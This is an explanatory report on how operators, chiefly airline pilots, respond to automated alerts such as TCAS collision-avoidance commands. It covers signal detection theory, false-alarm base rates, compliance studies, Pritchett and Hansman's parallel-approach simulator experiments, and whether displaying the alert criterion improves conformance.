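# Explaining automated alerts to the people who must act on them

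## What does an alerting system decide, and what does its operator see?

An alerting system automatically monitors for a hazard and signals a person when the situation meets a set condition. Examples include smoke detectors, cockpit stall warnings and bedside hospital monitors. The person who receives the signal is the operator, who may be a pilot, a ship's navigator, a plant operator or a nurse, and who has to decide what to do about it. Operators often hesitate over alerts that turn out to be right. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to help by having the system display its reasons. Whether that works depends partly on what there is to explain, and a single alert usually rests on several judgements.

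For example, suppose two airliners are coming in to land side by side in cloud, on runways 4,300 feet apart, and neither crew can see the other aircraft. One airliner turns off its approach path towards the other, and a few seconds later a display in the second cockpit shows the pilot a command to climb. The pilot sees the command, but to produce it the system had to estimate the first aircraft's position and motion, predict whether the two would come too close, decide whether the danger justified breaking off a landing, and choose a climb over other ways to avoid a collision.

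### Four sub-functions and two roles

In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (1997), Pritchett and Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used landings like this one to study how pilots respond to automatic commands. They split the alerting task into four sub-functions, each working on the output of the one before.

Information processing turns raw sensor readings into estimates of the current state, such as the other aircraft's position and closing speed. Sensors are noisy, so the system filters their readings, which delays the estimates. As a result, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, can take several seconds to register another aircraft's turn, which is a long time on a parallel approach.

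An alerting system calculates a level of hazard, usually by projecting the present situation forward, and then compares it with the alert criterion, the rule or threshold that determines when to raise an alert. The calculation can contradict common sense. For example, two aircraft flying exactly abreast at the same speed look dangerous, but only an extreme manoeuvre could make them collide, and the positions that are dangerous change with the other aircraft's speed. The comparison with the criterion is much cruder. Pritchett and Hansman describe it as a binary switch, in which the operator need not attend to the problem until the alert, when the designers expect the operator to attend to nothing else.

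Decision making selects a way to avoid the hazard. This is simple when there is one obvious remedy. Otherwise the system predicts the result of a candidate manoeuvre, checks it against a requirement, such as a miss distance of at least 500 feet, and tries again if it fails. The choice of manoeuvre and the timing of the alert affect each other. An early alert leaves room for a simple standard manoeuvre but will more often be unnecessary. Waiting makes the alert more likely to be right, but the situation may then call for a tailored manoeuvre, which the pilot may take longer to fly or may not agree with. Control actuation, the last sub-function, carries out the manoeuvre.

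A designer can automate as much of this chain as seems wise, starting with the first step. A traffic display processes information and leaves the rest to the pilot. A system that commands a climb does everything except fly the aircraft. On the SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, automation handled the whole chain. When it detected that one engine had failed, it shut down the other, because uneven thrust could have swung the aircraft out of control.

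Two systems can do equal amounts of this work but give the pilot very different roles. In an executive role, the system's output replaces the pilot's judgement, and the designers assume that the pilot will carry out the command quickly and precisely. In a supporting role, the system gives the pilot information to use in making a judgement. For example, a flight computer projects the fuel remaining at the destination and shows a message if it is low, but the crew decides what to do.

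Designers choose the executive role when they think a sub-function is too hard, urgent or tedious for a person. This choice affects what the display shows. If the pilot only has to carry out a command, the calculations behind it seem like clutter. Pritchett and Hansman noted that displays for parallel approaches had tended to show a simple alert without the hazard information behind it, to spare the pilot the calculation. But the pilot still has instruments, a radio and sometimes a view out of the window, and can use them to assess the hazard independently and reach a different answer.

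### Hits, misses and the threshold

Any such system will sometimes be wrong. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of distinguishing signals from noise, sorts the outcomes into four types: a hit (an alert for a real hazard), a miss (no alert for a real hazard), a false alarm (an alert without a hazard) and a correct rejection (no alert and no hazard). Pritchett and Hansman add two outcomes that matter when time is short. A late alert comes too late for any manoeuvre to restore a safe distance. In an induced collision, the aircraft would have passed safely if the pilot had not obeyed the alert.

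The balance between these errors depends on where the designer sets the threshold. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) describe an alerting tool as estimating the probability that its target is present and issuing a prompt if the estimate exceeds the threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more real hazards but also reacts to more harmless situations.

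Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, ran a simulated traffic alert at two settings, one neutral and one lower. Each run contained 46 aircraft on course to pass too close and 34 that were not. At the neutral setting, the system raised alerts for 36 of the 46 and 10 of the 34. At the lower setting, it raised them for 42 of the 46 and 16 of the 34. The lower setting produced six fewer misses and six more false alarms, so the system made 20 errors at each setting.

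How well a system tells hazards from non-hazards is a different property, its sensitivity. The usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, in standard deviations. For Wickens and Colcombe's alert, d′ works out at about 1.3 at the neutral setting and 1.4 at the lower one, which is hardly a change. Better sensors or algorithms raise d′ and can reduce both kinds of error. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind for the other.

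Designers usually set the alert threshold very low, accepting more false alarms so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to alert whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 100, and alerts close to that threshold will be false about 99 times in 100. Gadala and colleagues object that this reasoning treats the tool as though it acted alone. A smoke alarm set to detect the faintest trace of smoke may go off so often that people learn to ignore it, which may leave them in more danger than a less sensitive alarm would.

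### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms matter more when hazards are rare. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 situations, of which 100 are real hazards. If it detects 99% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the harmless situations, it will produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Real hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
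| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are correct. That share is the positive predictive value, and Bayes' rule gives it directly from the two rates and the base rate, the proportion of situations that are hazards:

P(hazard | alert) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

So about 9% of alerts are correct, even though the detector's d′ of about 4.7 is far higher than that of the alert in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment. Catching every hazard instead of 99 in 100 would raise the figure only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would help far more, making about half the alerts correct.

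Du, Huang and Yang (2019) work through a milder case in *Not all information is equal*. An airport scanner is right 95% of the time, 1% of bags carry a threat, and 16% of its alarms are true. They infer that, leaving aside the consequences of a missed threat, the officer need check only 16 bags in every 100 alarms, but this doesn't follow unless the officer knows which 16 alarms are true.

Most alarms from a system in use may be false or need no action. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control tools for which well over half of alarms may be false. In adult intensive care, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices produce roughly 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and over 80% of alarms call for no clinical intervention. Some of these may still reflect a real change in the patient, so the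 figure is not strictly a false-alarm rate, though the difference may seem small to a nurse who has just walked over to check.

An operator who sees only a light cannot tell a real alert from a false one, because the same light comes on for the 99 real hazards and the 999 false alarms. The cases may have looked very different inside the system, with one far over the threshold on clean data and another barely over it on a single noisy reading, but the light does not show the difference. A command does not show it either, because "climb" reads the same whether or not the other aircraft was going to pass at a safe distance. The operator can check the raw information, but this takes time that an executive system is meant to save.

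Pilots are slow to learn from experience which alerts are false alarms. Pritchett and Hansman define a false alarm as an alert given when the aircraft would have stayed safely apart without any manoeuvre. A pilot who climbs in response to an alert and then passes safely learns very little about whether the climb was necessary.

### Responding to alerts and to silence

An operator has to respond to both alerts and silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer named these responses compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is taking no action because the system is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside when a monitor sounds is complying with it, while one who stays with another patient because it has not sounded is relying on it.

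Wickens and Colcombe expect false alarms to reduce compliance, the "cry-wolf" effect, and misses to reduce reliance. In the worked example, an operator would have some reason to hesitate over alerts but almost none to doubt the silence, because a hazard is present only once in 98,902 cases without an alert. The evidence on compliance is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates, and its own participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

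Reliance can also depend on which statistic the operator knows. Du and colleagues had 60 people keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an automated detector searched drone photographs for threats. Checking the photographs meant leaving the circle. One group learned the detector's predictive values, another its hit and correct-rejection rates, and the rest its overall success rate. In the less reliable of two versions, the detector's silence was correct 92% of the time. Participants who knew that figure left the photographs unchecked on 84% of silent trials, against 38% for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. The latter group's extra checking lowered their scores on the circle task and brought no significant gain in detecting threats. Compliance did not differ significantly between the groups. A person who knows the hit and correct-rejection rates also needs the base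 rate of threats to work out how likely a silence is to be correct. The experimenters had not supplied the base rate, and even with it the person would have to apply Bayes' rule while busy with another task.

Trust is an attitude, unlike compliance and reliance, which are behaviours. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly than Meyer, for any dependence on automation.) Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the system is right. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See separate trust from behaviour because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do.

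The distinction matters for judging operators. Someone with calibrated trust in the system from the worked example would think any given alert was probably false, but might still reasonably act on every one if acting takes little effort and missing a hazard would be disastrous.

### Explaining an alert and describing a system

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. These parts correspond to a model that designers often follow, which Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, summarise as the automation's purpose, the rationale behind its advice and the projected outcome of taking that advice. An interface can provide transparency before any alert occurs. For example, one kind of explanation display is a traffic display with the alert boundary drawn on it, which the pilot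 can read while everything is still normal.

An explanation is information about why the system reached a particular decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) is concerned with courts and regulators, but its test also applies to cockpits. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the output. It should therefore answer at least one of the following questions, worded here as a pilot might ask them. Which counted for more, the intruder's distance or its heading? Would the alert have come if the intruder had been flying more slowly? Why did this turn trigger the alert, when a similar drift a minute ago did not?

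Feedback is information given to the operator about what the system did, or about how accurate the system's or the operator's decisions have been. In the experiments that Wiczorek and Meyer review, it is usually a message after every trial that the participant, or the alarm, was right or wrong. Some experimenters give only a summary at the end, which Wiczorek and Meyer think is closer to many real workplaces.

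Describing how a system works in general is different from explaining a particular decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it to explaining how to bake a cake, which one does by laying out the rules without reference to any particular cake. Much pilot training describes systems in this way, and Pritchett (2001), in *Reviewing The Role of Cockpit Alerting Systems*, discusses using it to make pilots more accepting of false alarms. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook, makes a related distinction between process-based explanations, which cover the care taken in building and running a system, and outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a specific result.

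General knowledge of this kind can calibrate trust. An operator who has learned that 9% of alerts are correct knows what to expect of alerts in general, but still can't pick out the 99 correct ones. An explanation of each alert might help them do so, depending on what it contains. Suppose the display adds that the closing speed exceeded its limit. If that limit is the alert criterion, the statement is true of all 1,098 alerts and doesn't help the operator sort them. To tell correct alerts from false ones, the operator needs information that differs between them, such as how far the reading exceeded the limit, or information they can compare with something they know and the system doesn't. For example, a pilot who can see the other aircraft and has heard over the radio that its crew is holding a safe course can discount an alert based on projecting its turn forward, but only if the display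 shows that the alert is based on that projection.

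## Why do operators delay, change or ignore correct alerts?

TCAS has an executive role, so its calculations depend on how pilots carry out its commands. When it predicts a collision, it displays a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed. It chooses the command assuming the pilot will respond within five seconds, pull up or push over at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity), and then hold the commanded vertical speed for as long as the display shows it. Pritchett uses "conformance" to mean following a command this promptly and exactly.

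The assumption that pilots will respond within five seconds leaves them little time to think. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds at a quarter of g to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who takes the full five seconds to respond reaches that rate after about eight. Each further second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate which will climb and which will descend, so a pilot who does something else also undermines the other crew's avoidance maneuver.

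### How often pilots follow TCAS

In a 1993 survey that Pritchett and Hansman cite, pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Pilots in a 1991 survey described delaying their response to the ground-proximity warning system, which warns of rising terrain, or manoeuvring less sharply than the procedure required.

The most recent large study uses radar. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed a year of recordings from busy European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The recordings covered over nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. (Aviation authorities speak of "compliance" here, but they mean what Pritchett calls conformance.)

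*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* shows that measured compliance depends on the scoring method. The stricter method compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the command with the speed required. Under this method, pilots followed 38% of commands and flew opposite to 34%. The other method allows for the five-second response time and the quarter-g acceleration limit, so a pilot who is still turning a climb into a descent can count as complying. Its figures were 55% and 1%. Most of the "opposite" responses therefore depend on how unfinished manoeuvres are scored. At 12 seconds, however, both methods gave a compliance rate of only about 55%.

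Pilots report better compliance than the radar figures show. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airline association, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, and *TCAS RA Survey* estimates from the results that pilots do not follow about 11% of commands. The radar figures also count weak, late and excessive responses, which a pilot might well remember as following the command. The fall from 24.7% to 11% between the two surveys may be a real improvement, but the 1993 figure covers deliberate refusals, while the later one includes commands that ended before the pilot could respond.

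The rules now leave pilots little discretion. The European rule, as given in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a command immediately, even if it contradicts an air traffic controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The FAA, the US regulator, likewise told pilots in *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* to respond promptly whatever they saw out of the window or heard from a controller. It issued the notice partly because of the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, in which at least one crew had failed to respond promptly to a command. Some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard a command when they can see the traffic, so EASA, the European regulator, has pointed out that the rule applies in all weather. Seeing or visually avoiding the other aircraft was still the most common reason in the recent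 survey, accounting for 45% of the commands that pilots did not follow.

According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), Europe now requires either the latest version of the collision avoidance system TCAS or a newer system, ACAS X. In the model EUROCONTROL uses to score pilots, they still accelerate at 0.25 g after a first command. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, they have only 2.5 seconds to respond if the command changes, and the most urgent changes require 0.35 g.

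### Two experiments on parallel approaches

Radar shows what pilots did but not why, so Pritchett and Hansman tried to find out in a simulator, using landings on parallel runways. Their first experiment used 18 airline pilots with an average of 15,200 flying hours, who had each received about seven TCAS commands in real flights. Each pilot flew 36 approaches to runways 4,300 feet apart. On every approach, the aircraft alongside strayed towards the pilot's. In two-thirds of the approaches, a version of TCAS gave alerts and commands, and in the rest the pilot had only a traffic display.

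Pilots who saw a command did not conform to it in about 40% of cases (155 of 382). Pritchett and Hansman scored a response as conforming if it met or exceeded the standard TCAS assumption, and ignored any turn the pilot added. When pilots had no command to follow, their own manoeuvres matched what TCAS would have commanded only about 25% of the time. The commands therefore did influence pilots, even though most would have chosen a different manoeuvre on their own.

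Slow reactions explain only part of this. Two-thirds of the pilots' responses began within the five seconds allowed, but only 61% of those matched the command. On these figures, about three in five failures to conform came from pilots who reacted in time but did not follow the command. Many of them turned, although TCAS commands only vertical manoeuvres. Pilots who did not conform turned significantly more often than those who did. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that a pilot who had turned away may have felt that the climb or descent was no longer necessary.

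Non-conformance was associated with closer passes. The aircraft came within 500 feet of each other on 4% of approaches and within 1,000 feet on 20%. These close passes were least common when pilots saw a command and followed it, and most common when they saw no command and chose a different manoeuvre. Pritchett and Hansman report a statistically significant difference between these two cases, but it combines the effect of seeing a command with the effect of following it. The pilots also chose which commands to follow, so harder encounters may account for some of the difference. Displaying a command helped even when pilots did not follow it exactly. It still alerted them to the need to act, and they came within 1,000 feet less often than pilots who saw no command.

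Pilots flew some approaches with the standard TCAS display and others with displays that also marked the path the neighbouring aircraft should have been following, showed the traffic on the main flight instrument, or did both. They strongly preferred the richer displays, rating the fullest combination 11 times as highly as the standard one for giving a clear picture of the traffic. But they conformed to the alerts significantly less often with the richer displays, and near misses were more frequent. Seventeen of the 18 pilots praised the marked path, and some said it freed them from monitoring how fast the other aircraft was closing. TCAS relies on closing speed, but the display had apparently encouraged pilots to judge danger by how far the other aircraft was from its path.

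The second experiment removed the alerting system to see what rule people would use on their own. Of the 19 participants, 11 were students who had never flown and only two were airline crew. They watched a traffic display while keeping a simulated aircraft's wings level in turbulence. The runways were now 2,000 feet apart. Participants pressed a button when they thought the neighbouring aircraft was coming towards them, then chose one of six escape manoeuvres.

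If they had judged danger as TCAS does, they would have reacted with a roughly constant time left before the closest approach. TCAS estimates that time as

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

Participants reacted anywhere from 34 seconds before the closest approach to 13 seconds after it. The sideways distance between the aircraft when they reacted was much more consistent, averaging 1,346 feet with a standard deviation of 345 feet. People watching for a fixed distance would produce about that standard deviation, because reaction times vary and the aircraft could close by 200 feet between display updates in the fastest encounters. The average distance was also about the same for fast and slow encounters, except in the very fastest, where participants reacted even later.

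A fixed distance is a poor guide to danger. Suppose the intruder is flying at 160 knots, or 270 feet per second. If it turns 45 degrees towards the other aircraft's path, it closes the sideways gap at about 191 feet per second and covers 1,346 feet in seven seconds. If it turns only 15 degrees, it closes the gap at about 70 feet per second and takes 19 seconds to cover the same distance. A system set to alert with ten seconds remaining would sound at about 1,910 feet in the first case and 700 feet in the second. A person who judges by a fixed distance of 1,346 feet would wrongly think the first alert early and the second late, though both leave ten seconds.

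The distance rule failed badly in the experiment's fastest encounters, in which the intruder flew straight through its own approach path at 45 degrees. In 91% of these encounters, participants reacted too late for any of the six manoeuvres to work. Displays that showed the intruder's heading, or projected its path 15 seconds ahead, did not clearly change the rule people seemed to follow. Participants' choice of manoeuvre was nearly as uniform as their timing. They turned away from the intruder 91% of the time, with or without a climb. These choices would still have led to near misses in 23% of runs, compared with 43% if participants had done nothing.

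Most of these participants were not pilots, and Pritchett and Hansman inferred the distance rule from when people reacted, which doesn't prove that the participants reasoned that way. But the airline pilots' remarks about the marked path suggest the same rule.

### From doubt to a different manoeuvre

A pilot whose rule differs from the alerting system's could still follow its commands without question, and can disagree only after deciding to check them. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) gives three reasons why pilots check.

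The first is fear that the system will fail. It may miss a hazard or command too weak a response, and real collisions are so rare that pilots hardly ever see it work and have little chance to build trust in it. Pilots with this worry watch for hazards themselves and may act before the alert, as the airline pilots did on 17% of their approaches. The system may also command an unnecessary response. One analysis that Pritchett and Hansman cite estimated that TCAS would raise false alarms on 10% of normal approaches to runways 1,800 feet apart. Pilots who suspect a false alarm wait while they look for confirmation. In the surveys of TCAS and of ground-proximity warnings, false alarms were the main reason pilots did not react at once.

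Pilots may also check an alert because they think the system lacks information or is designed for different aims. They may have the other aircraft in sight, or have heard on the radio where it is going. The FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) lists two concerns that TCAS does not take into account among the reasons for reluctance to follow a command: the wish to keep to a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the FAA itself.

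The third reason is that pilots may trust their own judgement more than the system. Pritchett and Hansman compare the pilot's confidence in each, which gives four combinations.

| | High confidence in own judgement | Low confidence in own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence in the system | Unpredictable | Pilot will probably follow the command |
| Low confidence in the system | Pilot will probably check or ignore the command | Unpredictable |

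Pritchett and Hansman think that when the two kinds of confidence are about equal, the outcome may depend on details of the moment. A pilot's position on the grid can also change during a flight, because a heavy workload or an unfamiliar situation lowers self-confidence. The grid could explain the effect of the richer traffic displays, which may have given pilots enough confidence in their own judgement to override the system. However, the experiment did not measure either kind of confidence, and a theory that makes no prediction in two cases out of four is hard to test.

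A pilot who decides to check an alert has to reconcile their own assessment with the system's. Some pilots may ignore the system altogether. Others may treat the alert as a prompt to look for themselves, or weigh it as one more piece of evidence. All of these responses turn a command that the designers meant pilots to execute into advice.

Checking an alert takes time, even if the pilot ends up agreeing with it, and it is work the system was supposed to relieve the pilot of. On a parallel approach, a collision may come only ten seconds or so after the intruding aircraft leaves its path. A pilot who disagrees may make a different manoeuvre or none. Pilots probably check more often than the rate of non-conformance suggests, because one who checks quickly, agrees and then conforms looks the same as one who never doubted the alert.

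### When the pilot is right to override

Sometimes a pilot who can see the other aircraft, or has heard its crew's intentions over the radio, really does know better than the system. But the evidence has to be very good, for the same reason that designers set alert thresholds so low. Let p be the pilot's estimate of the probability of a collision if neither aircraft manoeuvres, L the harm a collision would do, and C the cost of carrying out the command. If the commanded manoeuvre would prevent the collision, ignoring it is better only when

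p × L < C, or p < C / L.

If a collision is a million times as bad as an unnecessary climb, overriding a command to climb is justified only if the pilot believes the chance of a collision is less than one in a million. A glimpse of an aircraft through the window seldom justifies that belief, partly because it may be the wrong aircraft. But if the manoeuvre is itself dangerous, for instance because it would fly the aircraft into a hillside, overriding the command may be right even when a collision is likely. The European rule is much the same, since it allows a pilot to refuse a command only on grounds of safety.

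Commands to level off often test this reasoning. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) found in *What's Going On Up There?* that they made up 66% of all TCAS commands in the first edition of their radar study. Typically one aircraft is climbing fast and another is descending fast, towards assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart. Both crews intend to level off in time and the controller has separated them correctly, but TCAS detects two high vertical speeds and predicts a collision. Each pilot knows the altitude at which their own aircraft will stop, which TCAS does not. But neither pilot can be sure that the other aircraft will stop as well, and levelling off a little early has almost no drawback, so a pilot may be wrong to ignore the command even when they are right that it is unnecessary.

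Overriding a collision-avoidance alert also affects the other aircraft. The UK CAA's training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, warns that a pilot who fails to respond restricts the choices open to the other aircraft's system, making it less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no ACAS. A decision to override that might be reasonable when the other aircraft is unequipped is therefore riskier when its crew is relying on a coordinated response.

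### Mandatory or informed conformance

Pritchett and Hansman consider two remedies. One is to make commands mandatory and remove from the display anything that might give pilots the confidence to disobey. They note that a pilot who only follows orders can't catch the system's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for having a pilot, and that pilots may not accept the role. Designers also can't remove the window or the radio, so pilots would still have grounds for disagreement.

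Regulators have since adopted half of this remedy. They made commands compulsory but kept the traffic display. The radar results suggest that a legal duty alone does not produce prompt and accurate responses, but without comparable radar data from before the rule, nobody can say how much it helped.

The other remedy is informed conformance, in which the display gives pilots what they need to reach the same conclusion as the system. It would show the system's measure of the hazard, such as the projected time to collision, and the threshold that triggers the alert. Pilots could then quickly see why a command had appeared, and could still override it if they noticed something the system had missed.

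This idea is consistent with the first experiment, in which conformance fell when richer displays gave pilots more information. Those displays showed where the traffic was but not how TCAS judged it, so they made it easier for pilots to apply a different rule. *Pilot Situation Awareness and Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett, 1998) argues that better displays and better alerts do not bring the expected safety gains if the two seem to conflict. When Pritchett and Hansman displayed an alert criterion itself in a later experiment, participants' reactions moved towards it.

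Informed conformance also has drawbacks. It gives the pilot more to look at in an emergency, which executive systems were supposed to avoid, and it works only if the designers can express the system's logic in a form a pilot can take in at a glance. Pritchett and Hansman accept that some alerting logic may be too complicated for that. They suggest treating this as a limit on the alerting system as well as the display, since pilots may not follow commands whose basis they can't understand.

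In a later simulator study, however, Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*) found that pilots complied fully on 68% of runs and that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance. A training programme did improve it. Before a pilot ever sees an alert, training can correct the mismatch found in the second parallel-approach experiment. The UK CAA guidance requires pilots to show they understand that alerts depend on the time to the closest approach, not on distance.

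Designers can also reduce disagreement by changing the command. Prototype systems for parallel approaches always commanded the same climbing turn, the manoeuvre that participants in the second experiment chose most often. Pilots are less likely to question a command to do what they would have done anyway, but a system that always gives the same command cannot adapt the manoeuvre to the encounter.

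Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre removes the pilot's delay. Airbus fitted its A380 and A350 with this technology partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Airbus pairs it with a second function that reduces the number of commands in congested airspace, so pilots have fewer to doubt.

Automatic execution also carries out unnecessary commands, and it does not always raise compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, it increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. The 18 airline pilots in the first parallel-approach experiment ranked eight possible roles for an alerting system, and put fully automatic avoidance at the bottom along with no alerts at all. They preferred a system that gave them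 an alert and a manoeuvre to fly themselves. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command also remains legally responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

### Alerts that failed for other reasons

Both of Pritchett and Hansman's remedies are for pilots who notice an alert, understand it and doubt it, but many alerts fail before that point. Mumaw's *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* reviewed 46 airline accidents and serious incidents for NASA and found that alerting had failed in some way in 42 of them. Some involved two hazards, so there were 54 failures in all. None concerned TCAS, because the hazards in the review were mostly problems with the aircraft's own speed, attitude, height and configuration.

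| Point of failure | Failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No alert for the hazard | 17 | Airspeed fell too low on an aircraft with no low-speed alert |
| Crew did not notice the alert or hazard | 11 | Crew flew on towards terrain with the warning active |
| Crew did not understand the alert | 6 | Crew knew of a terrain warning but perhaps not where the terrain was |
| Crew chose the wrong action | 16 | Pilot responded incorrectly to a stall warning |
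| Crew carried out the right action badly | 4 | Pilot mishandled the recovery from a near-stall |

In 28 of the 54 cases, there was no alert or the crew seemed unaware of it, so an explanation attached to the alert could not have helped. Only six were what Mumaw calls failures of understanding, in which the crew knew there was an alert but not what the hazard was. In some of these, the crew needed very little explanation. On the Boeing 737, for example, only a horn warned of a loss of cabin pressure. The aircraft gained a light to help crews distinguish that warning from the one for an incorrect take-off configuration only in 2011, six years after an accident.

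The 16 wrong actions are harder to classify. In nine of the 13 near-stalls, the warning made the pilot aware of the danger, but the pilot's response was quite different from the correct recovery. In two cases, the pilots had not been trained to respond to a stall warning. In four others, pilots rolled the aircraft further over when they should have levelled the wings. These pilots may have misunderstood their situation, but telling them which way to move the controls would probably have helped more than telling them why the alert had sounded. Boeing aircraft had no bank-angle alert with that kind of guidance until 2016.

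The review contains almost no deliberate disagreement of the kind Pritchett studied. The clearest candidates are two crews who continued a landing approach that was too fast or too high despite continuous warnings. Mumaw thinks they may have been too fixated on the landing to take in the warnings, or may have decided to ignore them because they believed they had the approach under control. Accident reports rarely establish why a crew did not respond to a warning, and a review of accidents omits cases in which a pilot doubted an alert and nothing went wrong. A follow-up paper, *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019), examined 28 events in which pilots had lost track of the aircraft's speed or attitude. Alerting had failed in all 28, and in 20 the crew had not been aware of the hazard.

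## Does showing the alert criterion change how operators react?

If informed conformance works, drawing the alerting system's rule on the traffic display should make pilots react closer to the time of the alert. Pritchett and Hansman tested this in the third of their parallel-approach experiments, and Pritchett repeated the test later in 1997 with nearly four times as many people.

### Two rules for the same intruder

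Pritchett and Hansman compared two alert criteria. The simpler was a fixed boundary, which triggered an alert when the intruder came within 1,350 feet laterally, whatever its speed or heading. They chose that distance because participants in their second experiment had reacted at about that point on average, so the boundary approximated the rule people seem to use unaided. The Precision Runway Monitor, a ground-based radar system for parallel approaches, already gives air traffic controllers a similar alert when an aircraft enters a "non-transgression zone" between the two approach paths.

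Carpenter and Kuchar at MIT designed the other criterion for parallel approaches. They ran numerical simulations of encounters, varying the intruder's position, heading, bank and speed and allowing for sensor errors. They used the results to estimate, for each intruder position, the probability that the two aircraft would collide even if the threatened one climbed and turned away. Positions with equal probability form a contour, like a height contour on a map. The MIT criterion triggers an alert when the intruder crosses the 1-in-1,000 contour.

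The contour surrounds a "collision curve", the set of positions from which an intruder would hit the other aircraft if it kept its present bank and heading trend. The alert area extends 800 feet ahead of and behind this curve. How far the area extends along the curve depends on the intruder's speed, heading and bank, and the system looks up that distance in a three-dimensional table. An intruder that will pass well ahead of or well behind the other aircraft stays outside the area, but it may still cross the fixed boundary and set off a false alarm.

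In the experiment's fast encounter, the intruder never settles on its own approach path. It flies straight across the path at an angle of 35 degrees, on course for a collision, and closes the sideways gap at about 150 feet per second. The warning time under each rule follows from the distance at which it triggers:

fixed boundary: 1,350 ft ÷ 150 ft/s = 9 seconds before collision

MIT rule: 1,780 ft ÷ 150 ft/s ≈ 12 seconds before collision

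The intruder comes 430 feet closer in the three seconds between the two alerts, and an escape that would have worked at the first alert may fail by the second.

In the slow encounter, the alerts come in the opposite order. The intruder joins its own path, then banks 15 degrees and turns 15 degrees towards the other aircraft. It closes the gap at only about 60 feet per second, so the boundary triggers an alert 22 seconds before the collision. The MIT rule triggers one only when the gap is 960 feet, with 17 seconds left. At 22 seconds, a climbing turn would still almost certainly prevent the collision, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure.

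Pritchett and Hansman chose the encounters so that neither rule would always require the earlier reaction. A person who follows the MIT rule has to react sooner than one who follows the boundary when the intruder is fast, and later when it is slow. Pritchett and Hansman also included two encounters in which the intruder strayed but would not have caused a collision.

| Encounter | Fixed boundary | MIT rule |
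|---|---|---|
| Fast, on course to collide | Alert at 1,350 ft, 9 s before collision | Alert at 1,780 ft, 12 s before collision |
| Slow, on course to collide | Alert at 1,350 ft, 22 s before collision | Alert at 960 ft, 17 s before collision |
| Slow, would miss by over 1,000 ft | Always a false alarm | False alarm 46% of the time |
| Fast, would miss by 500 to 600 ft | Always a false alarm | Almost always a false alarm |

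The false alarms in the last row depend on how false alarms were defined. Pritchett and Hansman required a separation of 500 feet, so an alert for an intruder that would have passed at 550 feet counted as false, even though the pilot might have wanted it.

### The 12-person experiment

Of the 12 participants, three were flight instructors, six had some experience in light aircraft, and three were graduate students who had never flown. None was an airline pilot. Each participant completed 36 runs on a computer workstation. The runway spacing and the wings-levelling task were the same as in the second experiment, and the sidestick did not change the aircraft's path. When the neighbouring aircraft strayed, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought an escape manoeuvre was necessary.

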